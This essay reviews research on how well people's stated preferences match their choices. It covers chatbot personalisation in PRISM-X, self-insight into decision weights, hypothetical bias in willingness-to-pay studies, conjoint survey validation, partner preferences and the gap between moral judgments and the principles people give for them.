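Two years after PRISM, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited participants back to see whether a chatbot could make use of what they had said and rated. Each of the 530 who returned talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was a standard version of Llama, Meta's open model. The second had further training on everyone's PRISM ratings, and the third had similar training but also learned separate adjustments for each person. The fourth received a written description of the user. When people saw one reply from each, they picked their favorite as follows:

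| Chatbot | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on ratings, with personal adjustments | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% |
| Standard | 22.0% |
| Given a written description | 17.7% |

Chatbots given a written description of the user seemed to do worse than those given none, but the descriptions were not simply what people had said they wanted. For some participants, they contained only facts such as age, gender and employment. For the others, an AI model had summarized the person's own statement together with their past conversations and ratings, so the descriptions partly reflected their choices. The chatbots given descriptions also wrote the shortest replies, and people tended to pick longer ones. After Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the disadvantage in people's first choices was no longer statistically significant. They also caution that they used small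 models and did not optimize the descriptions.

The personal adjustments added little. On a scale of 0 to 100, people rated the adjusted chatbot 1.46 points above the one trained on everyone's ratings, which scored 4.33 points above the standard one. Most of the benefit therefore came from other people's judgments. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the personal adjustments capture preferences that people cannot put into words. The experiment doesn't test this directly, because the chatbot that received written descriptions had no training on PRISM ratings and may have done worse than the adjusted chatbot for that reason, not because the descriptions left something out. The descriptions did hold up well over time, with 92% of people agreeing that what they wrote in 2023 still reflected what they wanted.

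### How large the advantage is

The table compares four of these experiments, all of which measured how often a prediction was right. Comparisons within a row are more useful than comparisons between rows, because the tasks differ in difficulty. For the chatbot answers, the table gives the best result from each kind of information.

| Task | Using choices or ratings | Using statements | Using neither |
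|---|---|---|---|
| Lotteries | 74% | 71% | 65% |
| Emails | 61.3% | 57.7% | 58.9% |
| Literary excerpts | 62–76% | 61–63% | not reported |
| Chatbot answers | 65.9% | 65.9% | 65.8% |

Choices do better than written preferences by zero to four points, except on the literary excerpts, where the size of the gap depends on the method. The advantage is clearest for lotteries and emails, where every option combines a few features and each decision closely resembles the last. Only the lottery experiment both let people write whatever they liked and paid them to write it well. Its three-point gap is therefore the best available estimate of how much people lose by writing instead of choosing, though it applies to only one narrow kind of decision.

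In at least one task, written descriptions worked better than labeled examples. In *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024) had 37 people without programming experience build filters to remove YouTube comments they didn't want to see. Everyone had up to 15 minutes with each of three methods: labeling example comments, writing rules, and describing the unwanted comments to a language model. The researchers tested each filter on 100 comments that its creator had already sorted by hand. Descriptions generally produced better filters in less time. They caught more of the unwanted comments, without a noticeably larger share of mistakes among the comments they removed.

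A person can write "remove personal attacks" and rely on the language model to recognize them, whereas someone who labels examples has to convey the idea one comment at a time. Participants still found labeling easiest when they had a strong sense of what they disliked but could not define it. Many filters built from descriptions stopped improving within the first five minutes. Some people then pasted comments that the filter had misjudged into their descriptions, as examples of what they could not put into words.

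## How well people know the weights behind their choices

One possible reason written preferences fall short is that people don't know what drives their choices. Psychologists have studied this since the 1960s by asking people how much each feature of an option counted and comparing their answers with their decisions.

### Recovering the weights

The usual method is policy capturing, which Chen and colleagues applied to ratings of chatbot answers. A person judges many options that vary on the same few attributes. A regression then finds the formula that best fits the judgments and estimates each attribute's weight, which is how much the judgment changes, on average, when that attribute improves by one point and the others stay the same. The person also reports weights directly, often by dividing 100 points among the attributes.

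Suppose a traveler rates dozens of flights that have scores out of ten for price, travel time and legroom. The regression recovers weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The traveler, when asked, reports 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. The two sets of weights lead to different choices between these flights:

| | Price | Travel time | Legroom | Total, recovered weights | Total, reported weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
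| Flight A | 9 | 5 | 2 | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Flight B | 6 | 6 | 8 | 6.2 | 6.6 |

Flight A's first total is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.1. An assistant that relied on the traveler's report would book flight B, even though the traveler's ratings point to flight A.

Researchers usually summarize the match between the two sets of weights as a correlation. Here it is 0.92, which looks excellent, yet the traveler's reported weights lead to the wrong flight. The correlation is high because price has the largest weight in both sets, and it doesn't measure how far the traveler erred by spreading the points too evenly.

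Some studies calculate the correlation within each person, to see whether the attributes a traveler calls important are the ones that most affect that traveler's choices. Others calculate it across people, to see whether travelers who report caring more about price give it more weight than other travelers do. A high correlation within a person can be easier to get, because a traveler may do well just by knowing what is typical, such as that price usually counts for more than legroom.

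### The evidence that people don't know

The best-known case against self-knowledge is a 1977 paper by Nisbett and Wilson. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) summarizes it as claiming that people often misreport what influenced them and explain their own behavior no better than an observer could. In one experiment, people chose among four identical pairs of stockings and tended to pick the pair on the far right. They said they had chosen for quality and denied that position had influenced them.

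Newell and Shanks argue that these answers may have been correct. People looked at the identical stockings from left to right. If they switched to each new pair that seemed no worse than the last, they would end up with the rightmost pair while thinking only about quality. Newell and Shanks compare this to viewing apartments from Monday to Thursday and taking the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced that choice. Because the stockings were identical, people also had no real difference to report, so the experiment is a poor guide to choices between options that differ.

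Policy capturing avoids that problem, but its early results were also discouraging. In a review of this research, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, Harries (1995) credits Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971) with noticing that people commonly overstate the importance of minor attributes and understate that of the few major ones, as the traveler did with legroom and price. In a 1970 study, 98% of people reported using all four pieces of information they were given, but only 26% did. Cunningham (2017), in *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)*, reports that a 1972 study of stockbrokers found a correlation of just 0.34 between the weights they reported and the weights behind their judgments.

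Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, asked about 1,600 people to choose a high school for their children, real or imagined. Each person made 14 choices among three invented schools, which differed in features such as graduation rate and test results. They then reported what percentage of their decisions had depended on each feature. Across people, the reported weights correlated at about 0.5 with the weights recovered from their choices. When people rated each feature's importance from 1 to 9, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.40. Parents of high-school-aged children did no better than a mixed group of parents and non-parents.

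Using people's reported weights instead of the recovered ones would have changed 16% to 21% of the choices. Some participants also saw an overall grade for each school from a fictional rating website. The grade accounted for 12% to 17% of the recovered weight, but these participants reported giving it only 6% to 12%.

Even perfect self-knowledge would not have produced a correlation of 1, because 14 choices are too few to recover anyone's weights exactly. Cash and Oppenheimer therefore simulated people who followed their reported weights on every choice. The correlations for these simulated people were between 0.69 and 0.79, higher than for the real participants. But the simulation left out careless choices, which lower the correlation even for someone who knows their own weights. Poor self-knowledge probably explains only part of the gap, and the paper's statement that participants "did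 not know" their weights is too strong for a correlation of 0.5.

### Picking one's own weights out of a lineup

People may also report something poorly because they find it hard to express, even though they know it. Cunningham points out that in some experiments, people who seemed unaware of a pattern they had learned turned out to know it when researchers asked in a different way. If the same is true of attribute weights, people might recognize the correct weights without being able to state them.

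Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, had students judge potential roommates, following a similar 1989 study of job offers. They recovered the weights behind each student's judgments and asked the student to pick them out from among the other students' weights. Harries reports that students in both studies succeeded far more often than they would have by guessing. Students in the 1989 study were much less accurate when they had to state their weights. The stated weights correlated with the recovered ones at only 0.20 when students gave them before judging the job offers, and at 0.44 when they gave them afterwards.

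In the roommate study, Reilly and Doherty also checked whether a student's reported weights were enough to pick out the weights recovered from that student's judgments. They counted a success if the student's recovered weights were the closest or second-closest match to the reported ones. The four groups of about 20 students judged roommates on different sets of attributes. Matching by reported weights beat chance convincingly in only one group. In one of the other groups, the students themselves were still good at finding their own weights.

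This is the most direct evidence so far that people can recognize a description of their preferences better than they can write one. It's far from conclusive, because with 20 people in a group, matching could have worked fairly well without reaching statistical significance. Students also had to know what set them apart from their classmates, which is harder when everyone wants much the same thing in a roommate. Recognition was best in the group whose judgments differed most.

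*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), by Harries, Evans and Dennis, also reports a similar test that Harries ran on 32 British family doctors. The doctors had read descriptions of hypothetical patients and rated how likely they were to prescribe a drug, such as one to lower cholesterol or prevent migraines. Each description contained 12 or 13 facts about the patient, of which about four influenced a typical doctor. Around ten months later, each doctor looked at 12 bar charts of weights. One showed the doctor's own recovered weights, and the others showed those of randomly chosen colleagues. The doctor picked the three charts most likely to be their own, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

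For the cholesterol drugs, 17 of 30 doctors (57%) had their own chart among their three picks. For the migraine drugs, 12 of 30 did (40%). If all the doctors had been guessing, 17 or more would have picked their own chart in about one in 5,000 experiments, and 12 or more in about one in 20, so the migraine result is much weaker evidence. (Harries gives the migraine probability as 0.029, but that is the chance of exactly 12 doctors picking their own chart.) Seven doctors put their own cholesterol chart first and five put their own migraine chart first. Guessing would produce two or three in each case.

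The doctors must have known something about how they differed from their colleagues. Harries suggests that some may have looked for the chart closest to accepted medical practice, which could explain which doctors found their own charts. It cannot explain why so many did, because the average success rate would still have been about 25% if every doctor had looked for that chart. Doctors with typical weights would have succeeded more often than that, and doctors with unusual weights less often.

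But they may not have remembered it for ten months, because most had just made another round of decisions about cholesterol drugs for a related experiment. This may be why they did better with the cholesterol charts. Another likely reason, according to Harries, is that the doctors agreed more about migraines, so their migraine charts were more similar.

The results also give little evidence that the doctors recognized more than they could state. Harries repeated the test with charts of the weights that doctors had reported, and they picked out their own about as often as they had found their recovered weights, 60% of the time for cholesterol and 40% for migraines. Doctors who recognized their recovered weights had been only slightly better at reporting them than the other doctors, and the difference could be chance. Harries considered and rejected the idea that doctors know their weights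 but cannot state them.

Harries, Evans and Dennis propose instead that doctors know which information they pay attention to. In a second experiment, 30 doctors saw only the facts they asked for. Harries excluded 11 whose approach had changed or was too hard to model. Among the other 19, the importance ratings they had given earlier correlated at 0.65 with how often they looked at a fact and at 0.46 with how much it affected their decisions. This would explain why people overstate the importance of minor attributes. A doctor who always checks whether a patient smokes may call smoking important, even if the answer rarely changes the prescription.

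### Allowing for rules of thumb

All these comparisons assume that the recovered weights are correct. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, objects that the statistician and the person are both trying to reconstruct how the person decided, and either could be wrong. In one of Rakow's studies, a formula used seven facts to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When researchers ran a regression on the formula's predictions, as if a person had made them, the regression identified only five of those facts. A person who correctly reported using all seven would have seemed to lack self-knowledge. Shanks and Newell, in *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, a reply to commentaries on their review, agree that the wrong model can make people's self-knowledge look worse than it is.

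The standard regression formula can also misrepresent a sensible rule. Suppose a doctor considers a patient's wishes only when the case is serious enough to need a drug. Those wishes settle the serious cases, but the regression averages over all patients, including the many who never needed the drug. It therefore gives wishes a small weight, and a doctor who calls them important seems mistaken. This explanation is plausible in general, but Harries tested it on the doctors' data and concluded that it did not account for their errors.

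Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, built several rules of thumb into their analysis. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Each person made 100 choices, either between two homes to rent or between two movies, with a table showing how both options scored on nine attributes. The researchers then worked out whether the person had added up weighted scores or taken one or more of three shortcuts:

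- deciding on a single attribute, such as size
- giving equal weight to every attribute they cared about
- noting which option was better on each attribute, but not by how much

Only 40% of participants added up weighted scores in full. Earlier studies had assumed that everyone did.

The weights participants then reported matched the recovered weights well. The average correlation within each person was 0.80 in the first study of homes, 0.86 in the second and 0.57 for movies. When Morris and colleagues described the homes task to 147 decision scientists, their predictions of the correlation averaged 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and nobody predicted a higher correlation.

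Morris and colleagues also tested the claim that people know no more about themselves than observers do. They showed new participants all of another person's choices and paid them according to how accurately they worked out that person's weights. The observers' average correlation was 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, well below what people achieved for their own weights without being paid for accuracy. People might have done better because they know other useful things about themselves, not because they can look inward and see their weights. But if they were drawing on memories of past choices, one would expect those with more experience of renting homes or choosing movies to be more accurate, and they weren't.

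### Why the newer results are better

Some of the improvement comes from people who chose in simple ways. About half of the participants in the homes studies relied on a single attribute, and they could get a perfect score by naming it. But these participants don't explain most of the result, since the averages without them were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Using 100 choices per person also helped, because more choices make the recovered weights more accurate. The large samples make the averages more reliable but would not have raised them.

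The results differ from the school study's partly because the studies used different measures. Morris and colleagues averaged correlations within each person, which are higher if people know what most others care about, while Cash and Oppenheimer used correlations across people, where that knowledge doesn't help. When Morris and colleagues allowed for some attributes being more important to people in general, the link between reported and recovered weights was 0.65 and 0.74 for homes and 0.52 for movies. The movie figure is close to the 0.5 for schools.

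Not all the older results were poor. Within each doctor, reported weights correlated with recovered weights at between 0.63 and 0.72 on average, depending on the drug and on whether the doctors later recognized their charts. These correlations are higher than the one for movies. How well people know their weights seems to depend on the decision at least as much as on the method.

### What the list of attributes supplies

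Morris and colleagues gave participants a list of the nine attributes when asking for their weights, which makes the task easier than describing a preference without a list. But the stockbrokers, doctors and parents in earlier studies also had lists, and the observers reported weights for the same attributes, so the list can't explain why Morris's participants did better than those in earlier studies or better than the observers.

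All these studies are limited in what they show about articulating, because the researcher supplies the words and the person supplies only the numbers. Reporting weights this way falls between articulating and endorsing. The traveler who asked for the cheapest flight to Washington, for example, went wrong by not thinking of layovers at all. A form with a line for "length of layover" would have prevented the mistake, even if the traveler could give only a rough weight.

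The participants had also seen the same nine attributes in all 100 choices, with instructions to pay attention to how they were choosing. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may find an attribute's influence harder to notice when the attribute isn't set out in a table. Before showing any list, they asked participants to describe in their own words how they had chosen, but the paper doesn't analyze these descriptions, which would be a better test of what people can put into words.

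The questions about shortcuts came closer to testing whether people can recognize a correct description. Participants read an explanation of each shortcut and rated whether using it or not using it better described what they had done. Between 35% and 47% were right about all three, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. The decision scientists had predicted 36%. Most people therefore misidentified at least part of their method even with accurate descriptions in front of them, though some may have been right and the analysis wrong, because different methods can lead to the same choices.

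A list is also less useful for influences that people would disown. Cunningham imagines someone who unconsciously favors men but consciously wants to treat men and women alike. This person has no preference between two résumés that differ only in the applicant's sex. But if one applicant has a PhD and the other an MBA, the person consistently prefers the man, because they can't tell how much of their preference comes from the degree. Policy capturing would recover a weight for sex, while the person would sincerely report a weight of zero. That report would be wrong as a prediction of the person's choices, but it is probably the instruction they would want a résumé-screening assistant to follow.

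## How stated preferences relate to real choices and later satisfaction

Most of the choices described so far had no real consequences for the people making them, so they are also a kind of stated preference. Nobody moved into the homes in Morris's experiments, and no patient took the drugs that Harries's doctors rated. Economists have spent about fifty years checking whether people make the same choices when they have to pay. A smaller number of psychologists have asked whether people are later satisfied with what they chose.

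### What people say they would pay

Suppose one group of people says how much they would pay for an electric juicer, and a similar group gets the chance to buy it. If the first group says $30 on average and the second pays $20, the ratio of stated to actual payments is 1.5. Economists call this gap *hypothetical bias*.

*What Experimental Protocol Influence Disparities Between Actual and Hypothetical Stated Values?* (List and Gallet, 2001) combined 29 experiments and found that people overstated what they would pay by a factor of about three on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) included only studies that asked the real and hypothetical questions in the same way. Across 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the mean ratio of hypothetical to real values was 2.60, but a few extreme results, including one ratio above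 25, pulled it up. The median was 1.35, so in half of the comparisons people overstated by 35% or less.

Later reviews give different estimates of how much people overstate what they would pay. Kanya and colleagues (2019) report an average ratio of stated to actual willingness to pay of 3.2 from 159 comparisons, with ratios from 0.7 to 11.8. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* reports a ratio of about two, using 462 observations from 87 studies. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, found an average overstatement of only 21%.

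Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what people were asked to value. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at private goods, which people buy for themselves, while many of the other studies asked about public goods that have no price tag, such as a cleaner lake. List and Gallet found less exaggeration for private goods, and that result held up when Murphy and colleagues rechecked their data.

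People also exaggerate more about how much they would pay for expensive things. According to Murphy and colleagues, someone who says they would pay $10 would actually pay about $10, while someone who says $32.50 would pay about half of that. The exact figures may not be reliable.

Their simplest model gives a ratio of 1.84 for a stated value of $7.18. The general pattern, that people exaggerate more for products of higher value, is more dependable because Schmidt and Bijmolt also found it.

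Marketing researchers commonly advise against asking people directly what they would pay. They prefer to have people choose among several products that differ in price and features, and then calculate from the choices what each person would pay. This advice reflects the familiar claim that people judge options better than they can state their preferences, but the evidence conflicts. Murphy and colleagues found that choice-based questions led to less exaggeration of what people would pay. Schmidt and Bijmolt found that calculating a price from choices exaggerated it by about 10 percentage points more than asking directly.

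The two reviews sort the methods differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Murphy and colleagues count "Would you pay $20 for this, yes or no?" as a choice, while Schmidt and Bijmolt count it as a direct question. Both reviews could be right if yes-or-no questions work especially well. Values calculated from choices can also be wrong even if people choose sensibly, because researchers can test only a few prices and must estimate the values between them. Still, for ordinary consumer goods, people seem to do at least as well by naming a price as by choosing.

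Researchers often warn participants, before asking any questions, that people tend to exaggerate in surveys. This warning helps only sometimes. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined twelve studies of such warnings. Three found that the warning worked, and four had mixed results.

### Hypothetical choices and real ones

Exaggerated prices are less misleading when people exaggerate all of them to a similar degree. In many studies, people exaggerate the total they would pay and how often they would buy, but not how they trade one feature against another. A traveler might overstate how many trips they would book and still be right that saving an hour is worth $30 to them. Haghani and Bliemer (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, report that the bias is often negligible in health studies but significant in studies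 of transport and shopping.

Health researchers have checked some of these predictions person by person. In a *discrete choice experiment*, they fit a policy-capturing model to people's choices among hypothetical options. Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, pooled six studies that used such a model to predict whether each person would accept something real, such as a vaccination or a screening test. Added together, the results look like this:

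| | Accepted | Declined |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted they would accept | 565 | 135 |
| Model predicted they would decline | 73 | 71 |

The predictions were right for 75% of people. Predicting "accept" for everyone would have done just as well, because 76% accepted. The models correctly predicted the choices of 88% of those who accepted but only 34% of those who declined.

The predictions did contain some information. About half of the people predicted to decline did so, compared with about a quarter of people overall. The errors went in both directions. In a study of chlamydia screening, 19 people accepted a test that the model predicted they would refuse, and only two refused one that it predicted they would accept. In a study of tuberculosis treatment, the predictions were too optimistic for 30 people and too pessimistic for six. Quaife and colleagues suggest that people may be embarrassed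 to admit wanting chlamydia screening and may overestimate their ability to keep up tuberculosis treatment. Two of the studies followed up only about a quarter of their participants, who may not have been typical.

*Are Healthcare Choices Predictable?* (2019) reports a much better result, with over 93% of individual choices predicted correctly. But that figure comes from the most promising of several combinations of survey design and model, and the choices were meant to mimic real-world decisions.

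### Swiss voters and German employers

Until 2003, some Swiss towns voted by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's attributes, such as sex, age, country of origin, education and language skills. *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior* (Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto, 2015) compares survey answers with these votes, which are an unusually good standard because the researchers knew what information the voters had seen. In 2014, they showed invented applicants with the same kinds of attributes to 1,979 citizens of these towns.

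In the real votes, origin mattered far more than any other attribute. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rejected than similar applicants from the Netherlands. Each person in the survey saw only one of its five formats. The table shows, in percentage points, how far the attributes' estimated effects were from their effects in the real votes.

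| Format | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 |
| Two applicants in a table, must pick one | 4 | 21 |
| One applicant in a paragraph, accept or reject | 4 | 17 |
| One applicant in a table, accept or reject | 5 | 19 |

The average gap is a lenient measure. Most attributes had almost no effect in the real votes, so a survey showing no effects at all would also have come fairly close. The penalty for origin is a harder test. The best format reproduced it almost exactly, but the single-paragraph format, which looked most like the real leaflet, showed no reliable penalty.

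Hainmueller and colleagues think effort explains most of the difference. When people read about applicants one at a time in a paragraph, 72% accepted every applicant they saw, compared with 56% when they saw two applicants in a table. People also spent about 60% more time when they saw applicants in pairs, but they didn't complain more about the survey's length.

Comparing two options therefore seems to help, but having to pick one does not. People who had to pick gave far too much weight to how long an applicant had lived in Switzerland, perhaps because they needed a tie-breaker when two applicants came from similar countries. Labelers who must rank two chatbot answers they like equally could also need a tie-breaker.

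The survey was much worse at predicting how many applicants would fail. The best format predicted that about 21% of the real applicants would be rejected, but 37% were. As with prices, people can be generous on a survey and still weigh the features of the options realistically. The results also depended on who took the survey. When students and staff at a university in Zurich answered the version that made them pick one applicant, their answers showed no penalty for Turkish or Yugoslav origin, and the largest gap was 28 points.

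*Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024) compared German employers' real decisions about applicants with their answers in a survey. The researchers sent 3,002 fictitious applications to companies advertising apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same companies to judge very similar applicants in a survey, and 480 did. Applicants with Turkish names had been invited to the next stage 7 percentage points less often than applicants with German names, but in the survey the name made no difference. Yet the overall invitation rate was similar, at 54% in reality and 59% in the survey, though the two pools of applicants were not identical.

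There is only weak evidence that employers hid their discrimination in the survey. Employers less inclined to give flattering answers about themselves showed no penalty either, and neither did those who took longer over the survey. The survey answers also failed to match employers' real choices on a topic that nobody needs to be embarrassed about. In the survey, employers were 5 points less likely to invite applicants who had dropped out of college than those who had never gone. In reality, the dropouts did slightly better, although that difference could be due to chance.

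Some employers may not have known that applicants' names affected their decisions. Others may have judged the survey applicants by the standards they would like to apply. Employers' hypothetical choices failed to predict real ones even though the choices were careful and realistic, so we can't assume the Swiss result is typical.

### Ideal partners and real ones

Choosing a romantic partner is a useful test because most people have thought about what they want and care about the result. In *Sex Differences in Mate Preferences Revisited* (2008), Eastwick and Finkel asked students about their ideal partner before a speed-dating event, then followed their interest in the people they met. Men rated looks as more important than women did, and women rated earning prospects as more important than men did, but these differences did not appear in their interest in the people they met. A student's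 stated ideals also did not predict which qualities attracted that student at the event.

Li, Yong and colleagues dispute this in *Mate preferences do predict attraction and choices in the early stages*. They argue that people use these preferences mainly to rule out partners who fall below some minimum, and that ordinary speed-dating events include too few such people for the preferences to show. When the researchers included such people in their own events, men and women differed in the expected ways.

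A much larger study has since found that stated ideals weakly predict how people evaluate their partners. In *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024) tested 10,358 people in 43 countries. They measured how closely a partner's overall pattern across 35 traits matched the person's ideals, correcting for the fact that nearly everyone wants some traits more than others. People whose partners matched one standard deviation better evaluated them 0.19 standard deviations more positively on average. That figure fell to 0.11 when the researchers also controlled for how well the partner matched what people in general want.

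For single traits, the effect almost disappeared. If people who say that intelligence is very important really do care more about it than others do, a partner's intelligence should affect their evaluations more. On average across traits, this extra difference was only 0.04. So people's lists of ideals contain a little information about them as individuals, but it is spread across many traits, with very little in any one.

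These are also correlations, and liking someone can change how people describe that person or what they say they want. Changes in stated ideals don't explain the result, since the effects were similar for people who had reported their ideals before the relationship began. Eastwick and colleagues also found that both sexes, especially women, consistently underestimated how much looks mattered to them. Men consistently underestimated the importance of earning potential, and women overestimated it.

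### When giving reasons makes a choice worse

Two well-known experiments suggest that putting a preference into words can make the choice that follows worse, whereas in the evidence so far it was at worst uninformative.

In *Thinking Too Much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that trained tasters at the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked from 1st to 44th. Half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and the others wrote about something unrelated. The students' ratings correlated with the tasters' ranking at 0.55 on average for those who had not given reasons, but at only 0.11 for those who had. A second experiment found a similar effect on students' choices of college courses.

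The jam experiment judged students' preferences against those of professional tasters, but a student can disagree with the tasters without being wrong about which jam they enjoy. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues instead measured how satisfied students were with their own choices. Each student took home one of five posters, some of them reproductions of paintings and the others humorous. Only 5% of the comparison group took a humorous poster, compared with 36% of the students who had first written down their reasons. When the researchers called about three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters.

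Their explanation is that some qualities are easier to put into words than others. For example, it is easier to say why a joke is funny than why a painting is pleasant to look at. A person who has just written several good things about the funny poster may conclude that they prefer it, but their original feeling returns after the poster has been on the wall for a while.

Both experiments were small, and the effect doesn't extend to every kind of judgment. *When Does Explicit Justification Impair Decision Making?* (McMackin and Slovic, 2000) found that giving reasons made people worse at judging how much others would like advertisements, but better at estimating facts such as the length of the Amazon. Giving reasons seems to impair judgment mainly when the answer depends on a feeling.

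If the effect is real, a researcher who wants both a choice and an explanation should ask for the choice first. It could also have influenced Ellis and Huang's lottery experiment, where people wrote their instructions before making the choices that the researchers used as the standard.

### When the choice is the worse guide

The poster experiment uses people's feelings three weeks later as better evidence of their preferences than their choices at the time. By that standard, many ordinary choices are also poor evidence of what people prefer, including some that people make without giving reasons.

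Social media companies have an enormous record of such choices because they can see every click. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan present a mathematical model of a user with two sets of preferences, one impulsive and one considered. The impulsive preferences often determine whether the user keeps scrolling. For example, someone might open an app to read for ten minutes, stay for an hour and regret the extra fifty minutes. The company would see six times as much use and might conclude that the feed had improved. The model shows how more use can go with less satisfaction, but not how often that happens.

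In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 800 Twitter users on posts the algorithm had picked for them and on the newest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm picked posts largely by predicting what users would click on, like or share. Users slightly preferred its picks across all topics, so predicted engagement was a reasonable guide to their preferences overall. It was a poor guide for politics, where users did not prefer the algorithm's picks and felt worse about their political opponents after seeing them. Of the political posts the algorithm picked, 62% expressed anger, compared with 52% of the newest ones.

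Users in the experiment by Milli and colleagues judged actual posts rather than describing what they wanted, though the paper calls their answers stated preferences. The experiment shows that people can judge a post differently after a moment's reflection than their urge to click on it would suggest, but not that they could have described a better feed in advance. Ranking posts by the users' answers reduced hostile content but may have shown people more posts from their own political side.

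Temptation is the clearest case in which a statement deserves more trust than a choice. Quaife and colleagues give the example of smokers who sincerely plan to quit but have a cigarette when the moment comes. An assistant that learned only from their behavior would keep buying cigarettes. Habit can also mislead. Someone who has stayed with the same bank for twenty years may never have compared it with another, which is why Beshears and colleagues give less weight to choices people make by accepting a default. Some choices are also mistakes. If a traveler books a flight for the wrong Tuesday, the message "I need to be there on the 14th" is better evidence of what they want than the booking.

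Stated preferences have the opposite weakness, as the research on prices shows, because people can claim an admirable preference without giving anything up for it. A person who asks for more documentaries and then watches game shows may be giving in to temptation, or may never have wanted documentaries much. One way to tell is to see whether the person limits their own later choices when they can. Someone who pays for an app that blocks game shows after ten o'clock probably did want to watch more documentaries.

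## Moral judgments and the principles people can give for them

People usually expect reasons for moral judgments, but not for tastes such as liking game shows. Moral psychologists have used this expectation to compare people's judgments with their ability to explain them. They work out which principle fits a person's verdicts, then ask the person to explain those verdicts and check whether the explanation includes the principle.

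### The comparison with grammar

English speakers hear at once that "a big red ball" is right and "a red big ball" is wrong, but few could state the rule that size comes before color. Linguists treat such reactions as evidence that speakers know rules they can't put into words. The philosopher John Rawls suggested in 1971 that people's sense of justice might work in a similar way, and the legal scholar John Mikhail later developed the idea. *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (Hauser, Cushman and colleagues, 2007), which Mikhail co-wrote, distinguishes the *operative* principles that guide people's judgments from the *expressed* principles they give to justify them.

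The comparison with grammar is limited because a whole society can accept an unjust practice, whereas a sentence that all English speakers accept is good English, since their usage is the standard. So even if people do follow hidden moral rules, those rules might be bad.

### Three principles of harm

Before saying that people can't state a principle, a researcher has to show that they use it. Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, did this for three principles:

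- *Action*: causing harm is worse than allowing the same harm to happen.
- *Intention*: harming someone as a means to a goal is worse than harming them as a foreseen side effect.
- *Contact*: harming someone by touching them is worse than harming them without touching them.

They wrote pairs of stories that differed on only one of these points. In four of the stories, a runaway boxcar is about to kill five people. Frank pushes a man off a footbridge so that his body slows the boxcar. Evan drops the man by pulling a lever instead, so his story differs from Frank's in contact. Jeff could pull a lever to stop the man from dropping but doesn't, so his story differs from Evan's in action. Dennis pulls a lever that sends the boxcar onto a side track and also drops a man in front of it there. His story differs from Evan's in intention, because Evan's plan needs the boxcar to hit the man and Dennis's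 doesn't.

Visitors to a website rated 32 stories on a seven-point scale from "forbidden" to "obligatory". The stories formed 18 matched pairs, six for each principle. Among the 332 people in the analysis, average ratings differed in the predicted direction in every pair, and the difference was statistically significant in 17.

Each person then saw up to five pairs of stories that they had rated as the principle predicted. The two stories appeared side by side, with a reminder of which one the person had found more acceptable, and the person explained that judgment. The table shows how the researchers classified 526 explanations, each of which could fall into several categories.

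| Explanation | Action | Contact | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named a difference that accounted for the ratings | 81% | 60% | 32% |
| Named a difference that did not account for them | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Expressed uncertainty about how to justify them | 5% | 4% | 22% |
| Denied any moral difference between the stories | 2% | 13% | 17% |
| Blamed a mistake or added facts to the story | 10% | 32% | 29% |

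An explanation counted as a success if it named any difference between the cases that fitted the person's ratings, even one as simple as "Evan did something and Jeff didn't." Still, 95% of the successful explanations named the principle that the researchers were testing.

People may have found the intention principle hardest to state because, as Cushman and colleagues suggest, the relevant facts are less noticeable. Anyone can see that Frank pushes and Evan pulls a lever. To see how Evan differs from Dennis, a reader has to imagine the scene without the man, where Evan's plan fails but Dennis's still works. Intention and contact each changed the ratings by about half a point on average, yet people were nearly twice as likely to explain the effect of contact, so weaker judgments don't fully explain the gap in the table.

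People could often state the contact principle but were reluctant to defend it. One person felt fooled by the impression that pulling a line was more passive than pushing a man, and added that "that view is hard to justify now". Cushman and colleagues think people judged these stories intuitively, discovered the principle when they looked back at their ratings, and then rejected it. If so, people can refuse to endorse a principle that correctly describes what drives their judgments.

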